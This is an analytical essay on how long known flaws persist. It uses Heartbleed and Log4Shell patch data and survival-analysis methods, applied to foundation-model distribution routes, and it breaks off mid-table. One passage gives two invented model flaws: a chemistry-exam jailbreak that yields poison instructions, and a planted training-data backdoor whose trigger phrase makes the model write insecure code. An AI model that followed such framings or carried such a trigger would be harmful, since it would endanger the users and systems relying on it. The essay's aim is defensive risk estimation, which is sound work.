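# Heartbleed, Log4Shell and how long a known flaw in an AI model would survive

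## Why a known flaw outlives its fix

When someone finds a flaw in widely used software, its maintainers can usually publish a fix within days or weeks. Copies with the flaw stay in use for years, because publishing a fix does not install it. Researchers have measured this lag for several well-known flaws, including Heartbleed in 2014 and Log4Shell in 2021. Their measurements are a starting point for estimating how long a known flaw would last in a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model on which many companies build their own products.

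### Components and the products that contain them

A software component is a piece of code that one group writes and others build into their own programs. The components that matter most here are libraries. A library does one job, such as encrypting a connection, and a programmer who needs it adds the library instead of writing the code again. The library is then a dependency of the program. Libraries have dependencies of their own, which programmers call the program's transitive dependencies, so a finished product usually contains components that its developers never chose. Everything that relies on a component is called its downstream.

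Reuse of this kind is the normal way to write software. *Log4Shell and Endemic Vulnerabilities in Open Source Libraries* (Wilburn and Schmidt, 2022), a paper for the American research nonprofit MITRE, cites a study in which 98% of codebases, drawn from many industries, contained open-source modules, which anyone may copy and reuse.

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts traffic between computers. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten et al., 2014) lists the server products it affected, including the web servers Apache and Nginx, the mail server Postfix, the databases MySQL and PostgreSQL, the private-network software OpenVPN and a Bitcoin client. These products have little in common except that they need encryption.

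Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a library maintained by volunteers that Java programs use to record what they do. Log4j's flaws affected more than 35,000 Java packages, over 8% of those in the main public repository, according to ISACA's *Decoding Log4j Vulnerability Lessons Learned*. Many people who depended on Log4j didn't know it, according to GitHub's *Inside the breach that broke the internet*, which tells the story through one of the maintainers.

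### The two bugs

Heartbleed became public in April 2014. OpenSSL failed to check the stated length of one kind of message, so an attacker could send a short message labelled as a long one and receive up to 64 kilobytes of the other computer's adjacent memory. That memory could hold passwords, private data and the secret keys that protected the connection.

Log4Shell became public in December 2021. When a log message contained text in a particular format, Log4j would fetch code from an address given in that text, and the program using Log4j would run it. An attacker could take control of a machine by typing one line into any field whose contents the machine logged, such as a search box, a username field or Minecraft's chat window.

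### Four dates

A flaw has four important dates: when it is discovered, when a fix is released, when the flaw is publicly disclosed, and when the fix is installed. The fix is usually a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw, and it reaches users as a new version. Disclosure lets everyone, including attackers, know that the flaw exists. The Heartbleed dates below come from Durumeric and colleagues. The Log4Shell dates come from the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel set up to study major security incidents.

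| | Heartbleed | Log4Shell |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 21 March 2014 | by 24 November 2021, when the maintainers received a report |
| Fix released | 7 April 2014 | 10 December 2021 |
| Public disclosure | 7 April 2014 | 9 December 2021 |
| Fix installed | a different date for every server | a different date for every product, and again for every user of it |

Some companies patched Heartbleed before it became public. A Google employee found the bug, and Google patched its own servers the same day, eleven days before it told the OpenSSL team. The network companies Cloudflare and Akamai also got private warnings and patched early. Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper, whose products are used in a great many networks, learned of the bug when the public did. The owners of most other vulnerable copies of OpenSSL could not have started patching before then.

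The fix for Log4Shell may have revealed the flaw. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports the Log4j project, put the correction into its public code on 5 December and tagged a trial version the next day. On 9 December a Chinese security company posted a redacted picture of a working attack. The Cyber Safety Review Board considered it reasonable to guess, but could not verify, that someone had worked out the flaw from the trial version. After the release on 10 December, researchers found further flaws in Log4j, and the maintainers issued three more versions by the end of the month, so an administrator who had patched promptly had to patch again.

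Discovery, the release of a fix and disclosure each happen once, apart from any second or third patch. The fix then has to be installed on each copy separately, which takes up nearly all of the time a flaw survives after discovery.

### Endemic vulnerabilities

Wilburn and Schmidt use the phrase "endemic vulnerability" for a flaw that persists in software worldwide long after someone has identified it and published a fix. They attribute this mostly to the number of parties a fix has to pass through. Apache's patch repaired only Log4j itself. The developer of each application containing Log4j then had to issue an update, and each customer had to install it.

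Any of these people can fail to act. Some developers have abandoned their products, some owners do not manage what they run, and some devices cannot accept updates. Others would act if they knew they had Log4j, but it comes inside other software, so an organisation can have it in dozens of places without listing it in any inventory. Log4j also had no "customer list", as the Cyber Safety Review Board noted, so the maintainers could not write to the people affected. The search took a lot of work even for well-resourced owners. One US cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours protecting its own networks.

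New flawed copies also keep appearing years after the fix came out, because developers build old versions of a library into new products, often through a transitive dependency. Any estimate that assumes the number of flawed copies only falls will leave these out.

Seven months after disclosure, the Board adopted the term "endemic" and forecast that vulnerable copies of Log4j would remain for many years, "perhaps a decade or longer". The term sets no threshold, and Wilburn and Schmidt acknowledge that most software vulnerabilities become endemic to some extent. It describes the pattern and the reasons for it, but estimating how long a flaw will survive still requires measured rates.

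### How a foundation model reaches its users

A foundation model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. A company that builds a product on the model depends on those weights much as a web server depends on OpenSSL. Models are distributed by four main routes, which differ a good deal in who holds the copy of the weights and who has to act before a corrected version replaces it.

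**Alias.** The provider runs the model on its own machines, and customers send requests to it by name. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer version without any change by the customer. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* describes the alias "chat-latest", which points to the model that ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI's *Changelog* records its release on 28 May 2026 and updates on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October, each of which moved everyone using the alias to the newer version.

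With a **pinned snapshot**, the provider still hosts the model, but the customer chooses one fixed version by name and stays on it. The business editions of Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, are an example. According to GitHub's *GPT-5.3-Codex is now the base model for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026), that model will remain available to them until 4 February 2027, a year after its launch, to give companies stability for their security and safety reviews. GitHub promises to keep the model available and does not quite promise that it will never change, though a review would be worth little if it did.

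A customer cannot tell from a model's name alone which of these two routes they are on. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias that moves to the newest dated version, while the similar-looking "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed snapshot. Anthropic does not change the weights behind a fixed name, but it can change the safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for harmful content. A host therefore keeps some control over a snapshot whose weights are fixed.

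Good engineering practice favours pinning a model's version, because a model that changes without notice can break a product. In *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025) treat the lack of a pinned version as a fault in the customer's code, and their tool detected it in 72 of 200 open-source systems. They are surely right about reproducibility, but a customer who follows the advice won't get a corrected version until they choose to switch to it.

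**Self-hosted copy.** Anyone can download, copy and run the weights of an open-weight model. The maker cannot change a copy that runs on hardware its user controls. Lumo, the AI assistant of the privacy company Proton, uses such copies. Proton's *Lumo privacy* lists Qwen 3.5, GLM 5.3 and Apertus 1.5 among its models and states that they run only on servers Proton controls. If the makers of Qwen publish a corrected version, Lumo's users get it only when Proton installs it.

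A **derivative** is a new model made from an existing one by further training (fine-tuning), merging it with another model, or compressing it. The coding tool Cursor, which became Grok Build in late November 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*), offers a model called Composer. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026), the team took Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, continued its training on a large body of data, mostly code, and then trained it further by rewarding good work on programming tasks.

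A product can be updated constantly and still be built on the same base model. Cursor's Composer is a hosted model, and *Composer* describes releasing improved versions several times a day. Yet Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi K2.5 weights as Composer 2, although 85% of the computing that went into it was Cursor's own additional training. For a programmer using the tool, Kimi K2.5 is something like a transitive dependency. Only testing could show whether a particular defect in the base model survives that extra training, and the answer probably differs from defect to defect.

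### What counts as a flaw in a model

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design. The estimate uses a slightly narrower definition, a known fault that the model's maker would correct, such as a security hole or a harmful behaviour. This excludes traits that the maker intends, even if critics object to them.

Two invented examples show the range of possible flaws. In one, a model refuses to explain how to make a poison when asked directly, but some weeks after release users discover that it gives full instructions if the request looks like a chemistry exam. In the other, an outsider has planted documents in the training data so that the model writes sound code unless a certain odd phrase appears in the request, in which case the code has a security hole. Ordinary testing would be unlikely to expose this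 trigger, since testers have no reason to type the phrase.

Mundane faults count too, and they can be short-lived. OpenAI released two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September 2026. According to OpenAI, on 25 September it fixed a bug that had degraded their understanding of images. The company advised customers who use images to rerun their tests. Customers had nothing to install because OpenAI ran the models itself, so for a fault of this sort, releasing the fix also installs it.

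Disclosure practices are less settled for AI models than for software. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a study of how people report flaws in general-purpose AI, found that recipients of these reports do not by default share them with other groups. This matters most for what the study calls universal flaws, which can affect many systems. One company may repair a fault while companies running other models with the same fault have not been told there is anything to fix.

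### What the estimate has to answer

A warning about a flaw prevents later harm only if the flawed copies are gone before the harm comes. If it takes a month for half the copies to disappear and the first serious attack comes after three days, the warning will have protected few people by then. If the attack comes after two years, the warning's value depends on how many copies nobody ever repaired.

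Attackers moved fast once the software flaws were disclosed. Durumeric and colleagues found no sign that anyone had exploited Heartbleed before disclosure, but they saw attempts begin within 24 hours afterward, eventually from almost 700 sources. One company told the Cyber Safety Review Board that scanning for Log4Shell jumped less than two hours after publication. Disclosure let defenders act, but it also showed attackers where to look. The same would presumably be true of a hidden trigger in a model, because once the phrase is public, anyone can use it on the copies that remain.

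Surviving copies are a measure of exposure, though, and exposure is different from damage. The Board found that attackers had used Log4Shell less than many experts predicted, and as of July 2022 it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw. It added that nobody keeps authoritative figures on exploitation. How long flawed copies last is the easier thing to measure, and the estimate is confined to that. It proceeds in five steps:

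1. Read a patch-adoption curve, which plots the share of affected copies still flawed against the days since disclosure. The two features to look for are the half-life, the time until half the copies no longer have the flaw, and the plateau, where repair almost stops although flawed copies remain.
2. Choose the right precedent. Heartbleed mostly concerned a library that the operator of a server could update directly, while Log4j often sat several layers down inside other people's products.
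3. Separate the distribution routes. A provider can repair a model it hosts, or retire it so that requests to it fail, and it can do neither to a copy on someone else's hardware.
4. Correct for the ways in which a model differs from code, starting with whether a repair to the base model does anything for its derivatives.
5. Compute a survival time for each route and combine them according to how much use each route carries. A small share of use on a slow route can supply almost all of the flawed copies that are left after a year.

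## How to read a patch-adoption curve

A patch-adoption curve has the same form as a graph of how many patients are still alive a given number of days after diagnosis. Medical statisticians developed most of the tools for reading such curves, in a field called survival analysis. A copy of the software "survives" for as long as it keeps the flaw, so here survival is the bad outcome.

### The curve and the rate behind it

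*Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), an introduction for cancer researchers, defines the two basic quantities. For software, the survival function S(t) is the share of affected copies still flawed t days after disclosure. The hazard h(t) is the rate at which copies still flawed on day t get fixed. If 1,000 copies are flawed this morning and their owners repair five today, the hazard is 0.5% per day. It is also 0.5% per day when 200 flawed copies remain and owners repair one.

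Either quantity determines the other. Add up the hazard from day 0 to day t, call the total H(t), and S(t) = exp(−H(t)).

If the hazard is constant, operators repair a fixed percentage of the remaining unpatched systems each day. As fewer remain, the number of daily repairs falls and the curve flattens. A flattening curve is therefore not evidence that repair is losing momentum, which would require the hazard itself to fall.

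With a constant hazard λ, the half-life (when S(t) reaches 50%) is ln 2 / λ, or about 0.693/λ. Every further half-life halves what is left, as in radioactive decay, where the term comes from. Security companies have long used the term too. Qualys' *Laws of Vulnerabilities 2.0* put the half-life of critical flaws on its customers' machines at 29.5 days. The term is misleading only if someone assumes that two half-lives leave a quarter of the copies, which is true only if the hazard never changes.

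On a plateau, the hazard is close to zero while S(t) is still well above it. Heartbleed's curve reached one after about two weeks.

### Copies still flawed when measurement stops

Researchers nearly always stop measuring before owners have repaired every copy. For the unrepaired copies, the researchers know only that the repair time is longer than the period they watched. This is called censoring, and it makes a simple average of the known repair times misleading, because that average leaves out the slow ones.

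In *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) followed 1,861 flaws through the Java libraries downstream of them. When they collected their data, 59% of the flaws still affected more than half of their downstream libraries. Those flaws had not yet reached their half-life, so the data gave only a minimum for it. An average half-life based on the other 41% would have been misleadingly short.

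The Kaplan–Meier estimate is the standard way to handle copies that drop out of observation before they are repaired. It includes each copy for as long as someone was watching it. For each time tᵢ when repairs happen, nᵢ is the number of flawed copies under observation just before, and dᵢ is the number repaired. The estimated share of copies still flawed at time t is the product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all repair times up to t.

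Suppose a researcher tracks 100 flawed servers. Owners repair 20 in the first month, and at the end of that month the researcher loses track of ten others. In the second month, owners repair 14 of the 70 flawed servers still being tracked. In each month 80% of the tracked servers stayed flawed, so the estimated share still flawed after two months is 0.80 × 0.80, or 64%. Counting the ten missing servers as repaired would give 56%.

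The method assumes that the missing servers would have been repaired at the same rate as the visible ones, which Clark and colleagues call "noninformative" censoring. This assumption is often doubtful for software. A server may vanish because it was neglected and its owner stopped paying for it, or because it was well run and its owner put it behind a firewall.

### What to count

About a year after Log4Shell, the share still vulnerable ranged from a quarter to nearly three-quarters, depending on what people counted. Cloud Wars reported that one in four Log4j downloads was still of a vulnerable version, and cited a figure from the security firm Tenable that 72% of organisations remained susceptible. Zhang and colleagues counted the libraries in Maven Central, the main public repository of Java packages, whose latest version still depended on a vulnerable Log4j, and found 50% at 308 days.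 They also found that 392 of 973 fairly popular GitHub projects using Log4j (40%) still used a vulnerable version after about 15 months.

These figures are consistent with one another. An organisation with a thousand copies presumably counts as "susceptible" until it has repaired the last one, so this measure falls late. Judging a library by its latest version has the opposite bias, because the library counts as repaired once a corrected version is released, even if every product that uses it is still on the old one.

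Downloads are easy to count because the repository logs them automatically, but they don't show how many vulnerable copies are in use. Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* reports nearly 300 million downloads of Log4j in 2025, of which about 13%, roughly 40 million, were vulnerable versions. SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later* wrongly described an earlier Sonatype download figure, also 13%, as a share of "active Log4j installations". An automated build system may download the same file many times a day, while a company may download a file once and copy it to thousands of machines. A server set up in 2020 and never touched again generates no downloads, so the vulnerable share of downloads could fall to zero with all of those old servers still running.

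The shape of the curve also depends on whether every copy counts equally. Kumar (2026), in *Who Patches the Lightning Network?*, measured upgrades on a payment network built on Bitcoin, where independent operators run the machines, called nodes. The developers of LND, a program that many nodes run, disclosed a batch of flaws on 11 August 2026. On that day 14.9% of live LND nodes ran an affected version, but they held only 6.4% of the capacity of all live LND nodes, because operators of small nodes were slower to upgrade. For a foundation model, the equivalent of capacity is the share of requests that the flawed version answers, which could differ just as much from the share of customers still using that version.

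Even determining which copies still exist takes some care. For example, the Lightning network's public announcements still include nodes that have stopped running. In October 2026, 42.3% of announced LND nodes were on old releases, compared with 12.5% of the live ones.

### Fitting a curve to Log4Shell

The Maven Central figures are enough for a worked example. Zhang and colleagues report that the share of affected libraries fell to 65% in the first three months (taken here as 90 days) and to 50% at 308 days. The fit also assumes that the share started near 100%, which is reasonable because no corrected Log4j existed before 10 December 2021 and the number of libraries that dropped Log4j was negligible.

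*Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) gives the usual way to estimate a constant hazard from a single observation. If a share P of cases has had the event by time t, then λ = −ln(1 − P)/t. Here P is 0.35 and t is 90 days, so λ = 0.431/90, or 0.48% per day. The predicted half-life is 0.693/0.0048, about 145 days. The actual half-life was 308 days, more than twice as long.

Repair then slowed to a quarter of its earlier rate. Between day 90 and day 308, the share fell from 65% to 50%, an average hazard of 0.12% per day.

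A Weibull curve allows for this. It has the form

S(t) = exp(−(t/τ)^k)

where τ sets the timescale (by day τ, 37% of copies are still flawed) and k sets the shape. With k = 1 it is the constant-hazard curve again. With k above 1 the hazard rises over time, as it does for parts that wear out, and with k below 1 it falls. Engineers usually meet this last case in products whose defective units fail early, according to IEEE's *Weibull distribution*.

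Two measurements are enough to find the two unknowns, k and τ. Taking logarithms gives (90/τ)^k = 0.431 and (308/τ)^k = 0.693. Dividing the second equation by the first removes τ and leaves 3.42^k = 1.61, so k is about 0.39. Substituting k into either equation gives a τ of about 795 days. Assuming instead that 95% of the libraries were affected on day 0 would raise k to 0.43 but barely change the share predicted for 15 months.

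Since k is well below 1, the repair rate keeps falling. On the fitted curve, owners repair about seven of every 1,000 remaining libraries per day on day 10, about two on day 90 and fewer than one on day 308. Repairing half the libraries takes 308 days, and repairing half of the rest takes another 1,540, about five times as long.

The slowdown has at least two possible causes, which can't be told apart from the curve alone. Each owner's interest may fade as the news gets old. Or some owners may be consistently prompt and others consistently slow, so that mostly slow ones remain once the prompt ones have patched. The Lightning data favour the second explanation, at least for that network. Kumar found that nodes already more than one version behind when a new release came out had about a fifth of the odds of upgrading in any given week that other nodes had.

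Patch adoption slows over time in other datasets too, as it did for Log4Shell. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) cites data from almost 300 companies in which half of flaws were fixed within 100 days and 75% within 392 days. A constant hazard would have reached 75% in 200 days. Among LND nodes, half upgraded within 88 days of a new release and 76% within a year, where a constant hazard would have given 94%. The two-point calculation gives a k of about 0.51 for both. People still assume a constant hazard because it is convenient. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), for example, does so, with half the patches in place after about 100 days. The assumption is fine for the first few months but far too optimistic afterwards.

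### How well the fit holds up

Zhang and colleagues counted the GitHub projects on 1 April 2023, 477 days after Log4Shell entered the US vulnerability database, and found 40% still affected. For that day, the Weibull curve predicts 44% and the constant hazard predicts 10%.

This is good evidence against the constant hazard and weak evidence for the Weibull curve. A curve with two adjustable numbers will pass exactly through two points even if it is the wrong curve, so the GitHub figure is the only test, and it comes from a different population. The projects had at least 20 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, so they were probably better maintained than the average library. With 973 projects, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way, so the gap between 44% and 40% is slightly more than chance would explain if both groups followed the same curve. The test is also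 weak because any slowly falling curve that passes through 50% at day 308 has to be somewhere in the forties by the date of the GitHub figure.

A larger study, *Out of Sight, Still at Risk* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2025), fitted several standard curves to repair times from more than 132,000 Java projects. Its test of fit rejected both the constant hazard and the Weibull, and the researchers preferred a related curve, the gamma. But the Weibull had the best score on the other measure they used, and with millions of observations a formal test will reject a curve for quite small misfits. Still, it is safest to treat the Weibull as a convenient summary of a slowing process, because nothing about how people patch software requires that formula.

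### A share that nobody ever repairs

There is another way to explain a curve that flattens. Perhaps some copies will never get the fix, while owners repair the rest at a steady rate. If p is the never-repaired share, then

S(t) = p + (1 − p) · exp(−λt)

Medical statisticians call this a cure model because it was developed for diseases in which some patients never relapse. *No cure for cure models* (Putter and Andersen, 2026) describes the general version, in which the repairable part can follow any curve, including a Weibull.

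The simple version, fitted to the same two Log4Shell points, gives a p of 49% and a hazard of 1.3% per day for everything else. It matches both points as exactly as the Weibull does. A mixture in which 30% of libraries never get the fix and the rest follow their own Weibull curve fits equally well, as would many other models.

| Curve | Day 30 | Day 90 | Day 308 | Day 477 | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
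| Constant hazard | 87% | 65% | 23% | 10% | 0% |
| Weibull | 75% | 65% | 50% | 44% | 16% |
| Weibull, 30% never repaired | 77% | 65% | 50% | 45% | 31% |
| Constant hazard, 49% never repaired | 84% | 65% | 50% | 49% | 49% |

The last three rows are constructed to agree at day 90 and day 308, and they are within five points of each other at day 477. After ten years they range from 16% to 49%. A measurement at day 30 might rule out the bottom row, but it could hardly separate the two above it, which differ by less than two points that day. Early data come from the copies that owners do repair, so they are very little help in predicting whether the others will be repaired slowly or never.

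Even a visible plateau doesn't prove that the remaining systems will never be patched. Putter and Andersen simulated 5,000 cases in which the event eventually happens to everyone, but in waves separated by quiet periods. When they ended observation during a quiet period, the data showed a clear plateau and passed the standard tests for whether the plateau was real and observation had lasted long enough. A cure model then estimated that 54% to 56% of cases would never have the event, although the true share was zero. When they extended observation to the next quiet period, the same procedure gave 25%.

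Software repairs come in waves. The three largest bursts of LND upgrades, of 262 to 385 nodes each, came about a day after Umbrel, an app store that many node operators use, published a new version. Someone who stopped measuring shortly before one of these bursts could easily have mistaken the lull for a plateau.

The choice between these curves has little effect on an estimate one or two years ahead but largely determines one a decade ahead. An estimate for a decade should therefore give the results under both assumptions.

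### Exposure as an area

The half-life describes one point on the curve. Total exposure depends on how many copies were flawed and for how long, which the area under S(t) measures. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, show that the area up to a chosen date equals the average time a case survived up to that date.

The area under the Weibull curve for Log4Shell up to day 477 is about 268 days, which means the average library was affected for about 268 of the first 477 days. At that average, 1,000 libraries would have accumulated about 268,000 library-days of exposure. The constant-hazard curve gives only 188 days per library.

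Most of the exposure comes after the half-life. Over ten years, the area under the Weibull curve is about 1,075 days, of which 189 (18%) fall before the half-life. The curve with 49% never repaired gives about 1,830 days over the same period, and its area grows without limit as the period is extended. The area is therefore meaningful only with a stated end date, and any part of it beyond the last measurement is extrapolation.

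The area under the curve counts every unpatched day as equally dangerous, which is probably wrong. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* fits a Weibull curve to the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first known exploitation, and gets a k of 0.6, or 0.5 if it includes flaws that attackers used before disclosure. A k below 1 means that attacks, like repairs, are most likely to begin early. An estimate of expected harm, and not just exposure, should therefore give the first weeks extra weight, which makes the long tail matter somewhat less than its area suggests.

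### Common errors

A patch-adoption curve that starts at the first scan can miss the fastest patching. Durumeric and colleagues first scanned popular websites for Heartbleed two days after disclosure and found that 11.5% of those with encrypted connections were vulnerable. They estimated that between 24% and 55% had been vulnerable at the start, so owners had already fixed roughly half to four-fifths of the vulnerable sites. Eight weeks after disclosure, 3.1% were still vulnerable. Fitting a constant hazard to the first and last scans gives a half-life of about 30 days, but the true half-life, counted from disclosure, was about two days or less.

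The curve can also start too early. *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (2025) measures repair times from the first release that contained the flaw, so they can include months or years before anyone knew about it. When a fix comes out long before the disclosure, a curve that starts at disclosure covers only the people who were slow to upgrade. In the August 2026 batch, LND's maintainers had fixed six of the flaws 446 days before announcing them. By the time of the announcement, most operators had upgraded routinely, and the remaining 14.9% were the slowest of the original population.

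**Changing the denominator.** S(t) follows one fixed group of copies. Many published figures instead give the flawed share of all copies that exist on the day, which falls when new, corrected copies arrive, even if nobody repairs an old one. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked internet-facing servers running Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware. The share of servers on versions affected by one security flaw fell from 55% to 24% in seven months. But the study also followed individual addresses, and for the five flaws it examined, between 0.43% and 2.90% of the affected addresses had upgraded by the end.

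A host that disappears from a scan has not necessarily been repaired. Between 30% and 65% of the affected Ollama addresses had disappeared. Some of their owners may have upgraded and come back at a different address, so the true repair rate could be higher than 2.90%, but the data don't support counting all of them as repaired. Failed tests can cause the same error. The Heartbleed scanner recorded a server as safe if the test timed out, and Durumeric and colleagues estimated that this misclassified 6.5% to 10.5% of hosts.

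A patched machine becomes vulnerable again if someone installs an old version of the software, or a new application that contains the old code (Dumitraș, 2015).

How to count servers that disappear from the data depends on what the curve is for. A server that its owner has switched off can't be attacked, so it belongs with the repaired ones when measuring exposure, but not when measuring how fast owners patch. Putter and Andersen argue that treating it as censored isn't quite right either, because that estimates how many repairs there would be if nobody ever switched a server off. They would record departures as a separate outcome, as Kumar did for the nodes exposed in August 2026. Two months later, 71% were still live on an affected version, 10% had upgraded and 20% were no longer live. Counting the last two groups together as repaired would have tripled the apparent repair rate.

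## What the Heartbleed scans measured

Anyone can test a server for Heartbleed over the internet, without its owner's help. Several groups could therefore count vulnerable machines within days of disclosure, and some repeated their counts for years.

### A harmless test

A heartbeat is a short message that one computer sends over an encrypted connection to check that the other is still there. It contains some data, a number giving the data's length, and random padding, and the receiving computer sends the data back. OpenSSL failed to check the stated length, and the patch makes it discard any request that overstates the length of its data. Websites had no real use for heartbeats, but OpenSSL supported them by default. To turn them off, an operator had to recompile the library, which was probably more work than installing the new version.

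Durumeric and colleagues scanned millions of servers for Heartbleed without using real attacks, which would have meant reading strangers' memory. They sent each server a heartbeat with no data, no padding and a stated length of zero. The standard requires servers to ignore such a message, and patched copies of OpenSSL did, while vulnerable copies replied with only random padding. That reply revealed the bug without exposing private data.

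The test never marked a safe server as vulnerable, but it missed some vulnerable ones because of timeouts. The team compared two full scans a week apart and estimated that these misses made up 6.5% to 10.5% of hosts. The lower figure is the share of hosts that looked safe in the first scan and vulnerable in the second. The upper figure comes from the second scan, which also tried to fetch each server's home page, since a successful fetch proved that the test had run. The fetch failed for 24% of hosts, and the test had marked 44% of those as safe, so at most 10.5% of all hosts could have been wrongly marked safe.

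That lower figure assumes that nobody turns a safe server into a vulnerable one, which may not be quite true. According to Help Net Security's *A month after Heartbleed, many servers are still vulnerable*, the software developer Yngve Pettersen found that 20% of the servers vulnerable in his latest scan had not been vulnerable earlier. Some had probably changed address. He suspected that other administrators, under pressure to do something, had upgraded an unaffected server to a newer version that contained the bug. (Pettersen later withdrew his findings about one make of server because of a fault in his own test.)

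Correcting for the missed servers would raise the first reading for popular sites from 11.5% to between 12% and 13%. It would barely change the shape of the curve, because the misses did not cluster at particular addresses.

### The curve

Durumeric and colleagues tracked the million most popular websites, as ranked by the traffic-measurement company Alexa, and all public addresses under IPv4, the older internet numbering system. They tested a fresh 1% sample of the IPv4 addresses every eight hours. In both groups they looked mainly at HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic.

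The curve is steepest over the first two days, but that part is also the least certain, because nobody had counted vulnerable sites before the announcement and the team had to infer the starting level. Two days after disclosure, 60% of the HTTPS sites in the top million supported heartbeats, and 91% of those ran web-server software known to be affected. If all of these had been vulnerable, the starting level was about 55%. For a lower bound, the team used a survey of support for two newer versions of the encryption protocol, which OpenSSL had introduced in the same release as heartbeats. About a third of sites supported them, and 73% of those ran affected software, which gives 24%.

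After that, there are real measurements for the top million. The vulnerable share was 11.5% on 9 April and 3.1% on 4 June, and Censys' *Heartbleed Bug Health Report* (2014), a running tally by the same team, gives 5.2% for 16 April. The average hazard was thus at least 37% a day for the first two days, about 11% a day for the next week and about 1% a day from then until 4 June.

The vulnerable share of all HTTPS hosts fell from 6.0% to 1.9% over the same eight weeks. Patching may explain little of the later decline. From 23 April to 4 June, the share fell by about 0.7% of its value per day. But when the team followed individual hosts from 24 April to 1 May, only 0.36% of the vulnerable ones they could properly retest had become safe, or about 0.05% per day. At that rate, the half-life would be more than three and a half years. A week is a short sample, and this comparison left out hosts that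 had changed their certificates, some of which had presumably patched. Still, the difference between the two rates is large enough to suggest that many machines left the count by going offline or changing address.

### A few operators moved it

The largest sites patched fastest. At least 44 of the top 100 had been vulnerable, but only five were still vulnerable 22 hours after disclosure. By the time of the first scan, all of the top 500 had patched, and the most popular site still vulnerable ranked 689th. Lower-ranked sites patched more slowly. An independent scan of the top 10,000, also at 22 hours, found that 630 of the 4,317 sites using HTTPS were vulnerable, about 15%.

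The vulnerable share of all hosts dropped from 4.6% to 2.6% between the afternoon of 22 April and the afternoon of 23 April, about half of the total fall over eight weeks. A handful of hosting companies caused the drop. In the first eight hours, Minotavar Computers patched 29% of its systems, ZeXoTeK IT-Services 60% and Euclid Systems 43%. Minotavar had patched the rest of its systems by the next afternoon.

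These companies mattered so much because a few networks held most of the vulnerable hosts. On 9 April, ten networks held 57% of them but only 8.6% of all HTTPS hosts. Minotavar alone held 18.5% of the vulnerable hosts. Nine of the ten networks belonged to hosting companies or cloud providers. The tenth was Comcast's, where the vulnerable machines were firewalls and similar devices made by Fortinet.

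The half-life for all hosts, measured from the first scan, was 14 days because these few companies acted when they did. If they had waited until June and everyone else had behaved the same, it would have been more than eight weeks.

Fitting a smooth curve means assuming that each copy has an independent chance of repair, which was badly wrong for Heartbleed. Anyone making an estimate for another component should first list the operators who hold large blocks of copies and guess separately when each will act. A fitted curve is better suited to the remaining scattered copies.

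### What was left

Much of the remainder was equipment people don't think of as servers. Durumeric and colleagues identified 74 kinds of affected device or packaged software, including printers, storage devices, firewalls, security cameras and a point-of-sale system for pizza restaurants. In their full scan of 24 April, embedded devices like these made up 56% of the 588,686 vulnerable hosts. The team thought administrators probably had no way to patch many of them at the time.

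Robert Graham, who runs the security firm Errata Security, found much the same when he scanned the internet six months after disclosure. Vice quoted his list of what remained vulnerable: cameras, storage devices, home routers, private-network equipment and forgotten virtual machines in data centres. He counted 9,000 vulnerable Hikvision cameras, up from about 6,000 in June, and nobody had an immediate explanation for the rise.

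In January 2017, the device search engine Shodan listed about 200,000 services vulnerable to Heartbleed, and more than 70,000 of the affected devices had expired certificates (Paganini, *Roughly 200,000 Devices still affected by the Heartbleed vulnerability*). Browsers normally warn visitors about an expired certificate, so an owner who leaves one in place for long probably isn't checking the machine.

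CERT.at, Austria's computer emergency team, reported in *Heartbleed* (2017) that 1,557 .at web domains were still vulnerable. Two servers hosted 83% of them. One held unused domains, and the other displayed only a notice that the domain was for sale. CERT.at concluded that the remaining vulnerable servers mostly did not host relevant content.

That is reassuring about websites, but less so about other devices. A forgotten firewall or camera may have no visitors and still give an attacker a way into a private network. Not all the owners were careless. Durumeric and colleagues surveyed network operators during a notification trial, and all 17 who replied already knew about Heartbleed and had done some repairs. They usually explained that their own scans had missed the remaining vulnerable machines or that they did not directly control them.

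So the machines that stay unpatched longest are largely ones that nobody maintains or that their maintainers cannot fix. More publicity would have done little for either group. An estimate of how long a flaw in an AI model would survive needs a separate repair rate for model copies in the same position, because the behaviour of large operators gives no information about them.

### Counts that cannot be joined

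News reports often describe Heartbleed's decline as 600,000 vulnerable servers, then 300,000, then 200,000. The first two counts are Graham's and the third is Shodan's. Errata Security's *600,000 servers vulnerable to heartbleed* (2014) gives Graham's first count. Kennedy (2014) reported the second in *300k servers worldwide still vulnerable to Heartbleed a month after discovery*, and Nextgov's *Two Months Later, Heartbleed is Still a Major Issue* (2014) reported the third. The Chinese security company Knownsec ran a separate census in 2014 and repeated it a year later. Its *Annual Global Census on “Heartbleed” Vulnerability* (2015) compares the two.

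| Date | Who counted | What they counted | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April 2014 | Durumeric and colleagues | HTTPS hosts, from a 1% sample | about 2.0 million |
| 9 April 2014 | Graham | HTTPS addresses | 615,268 |
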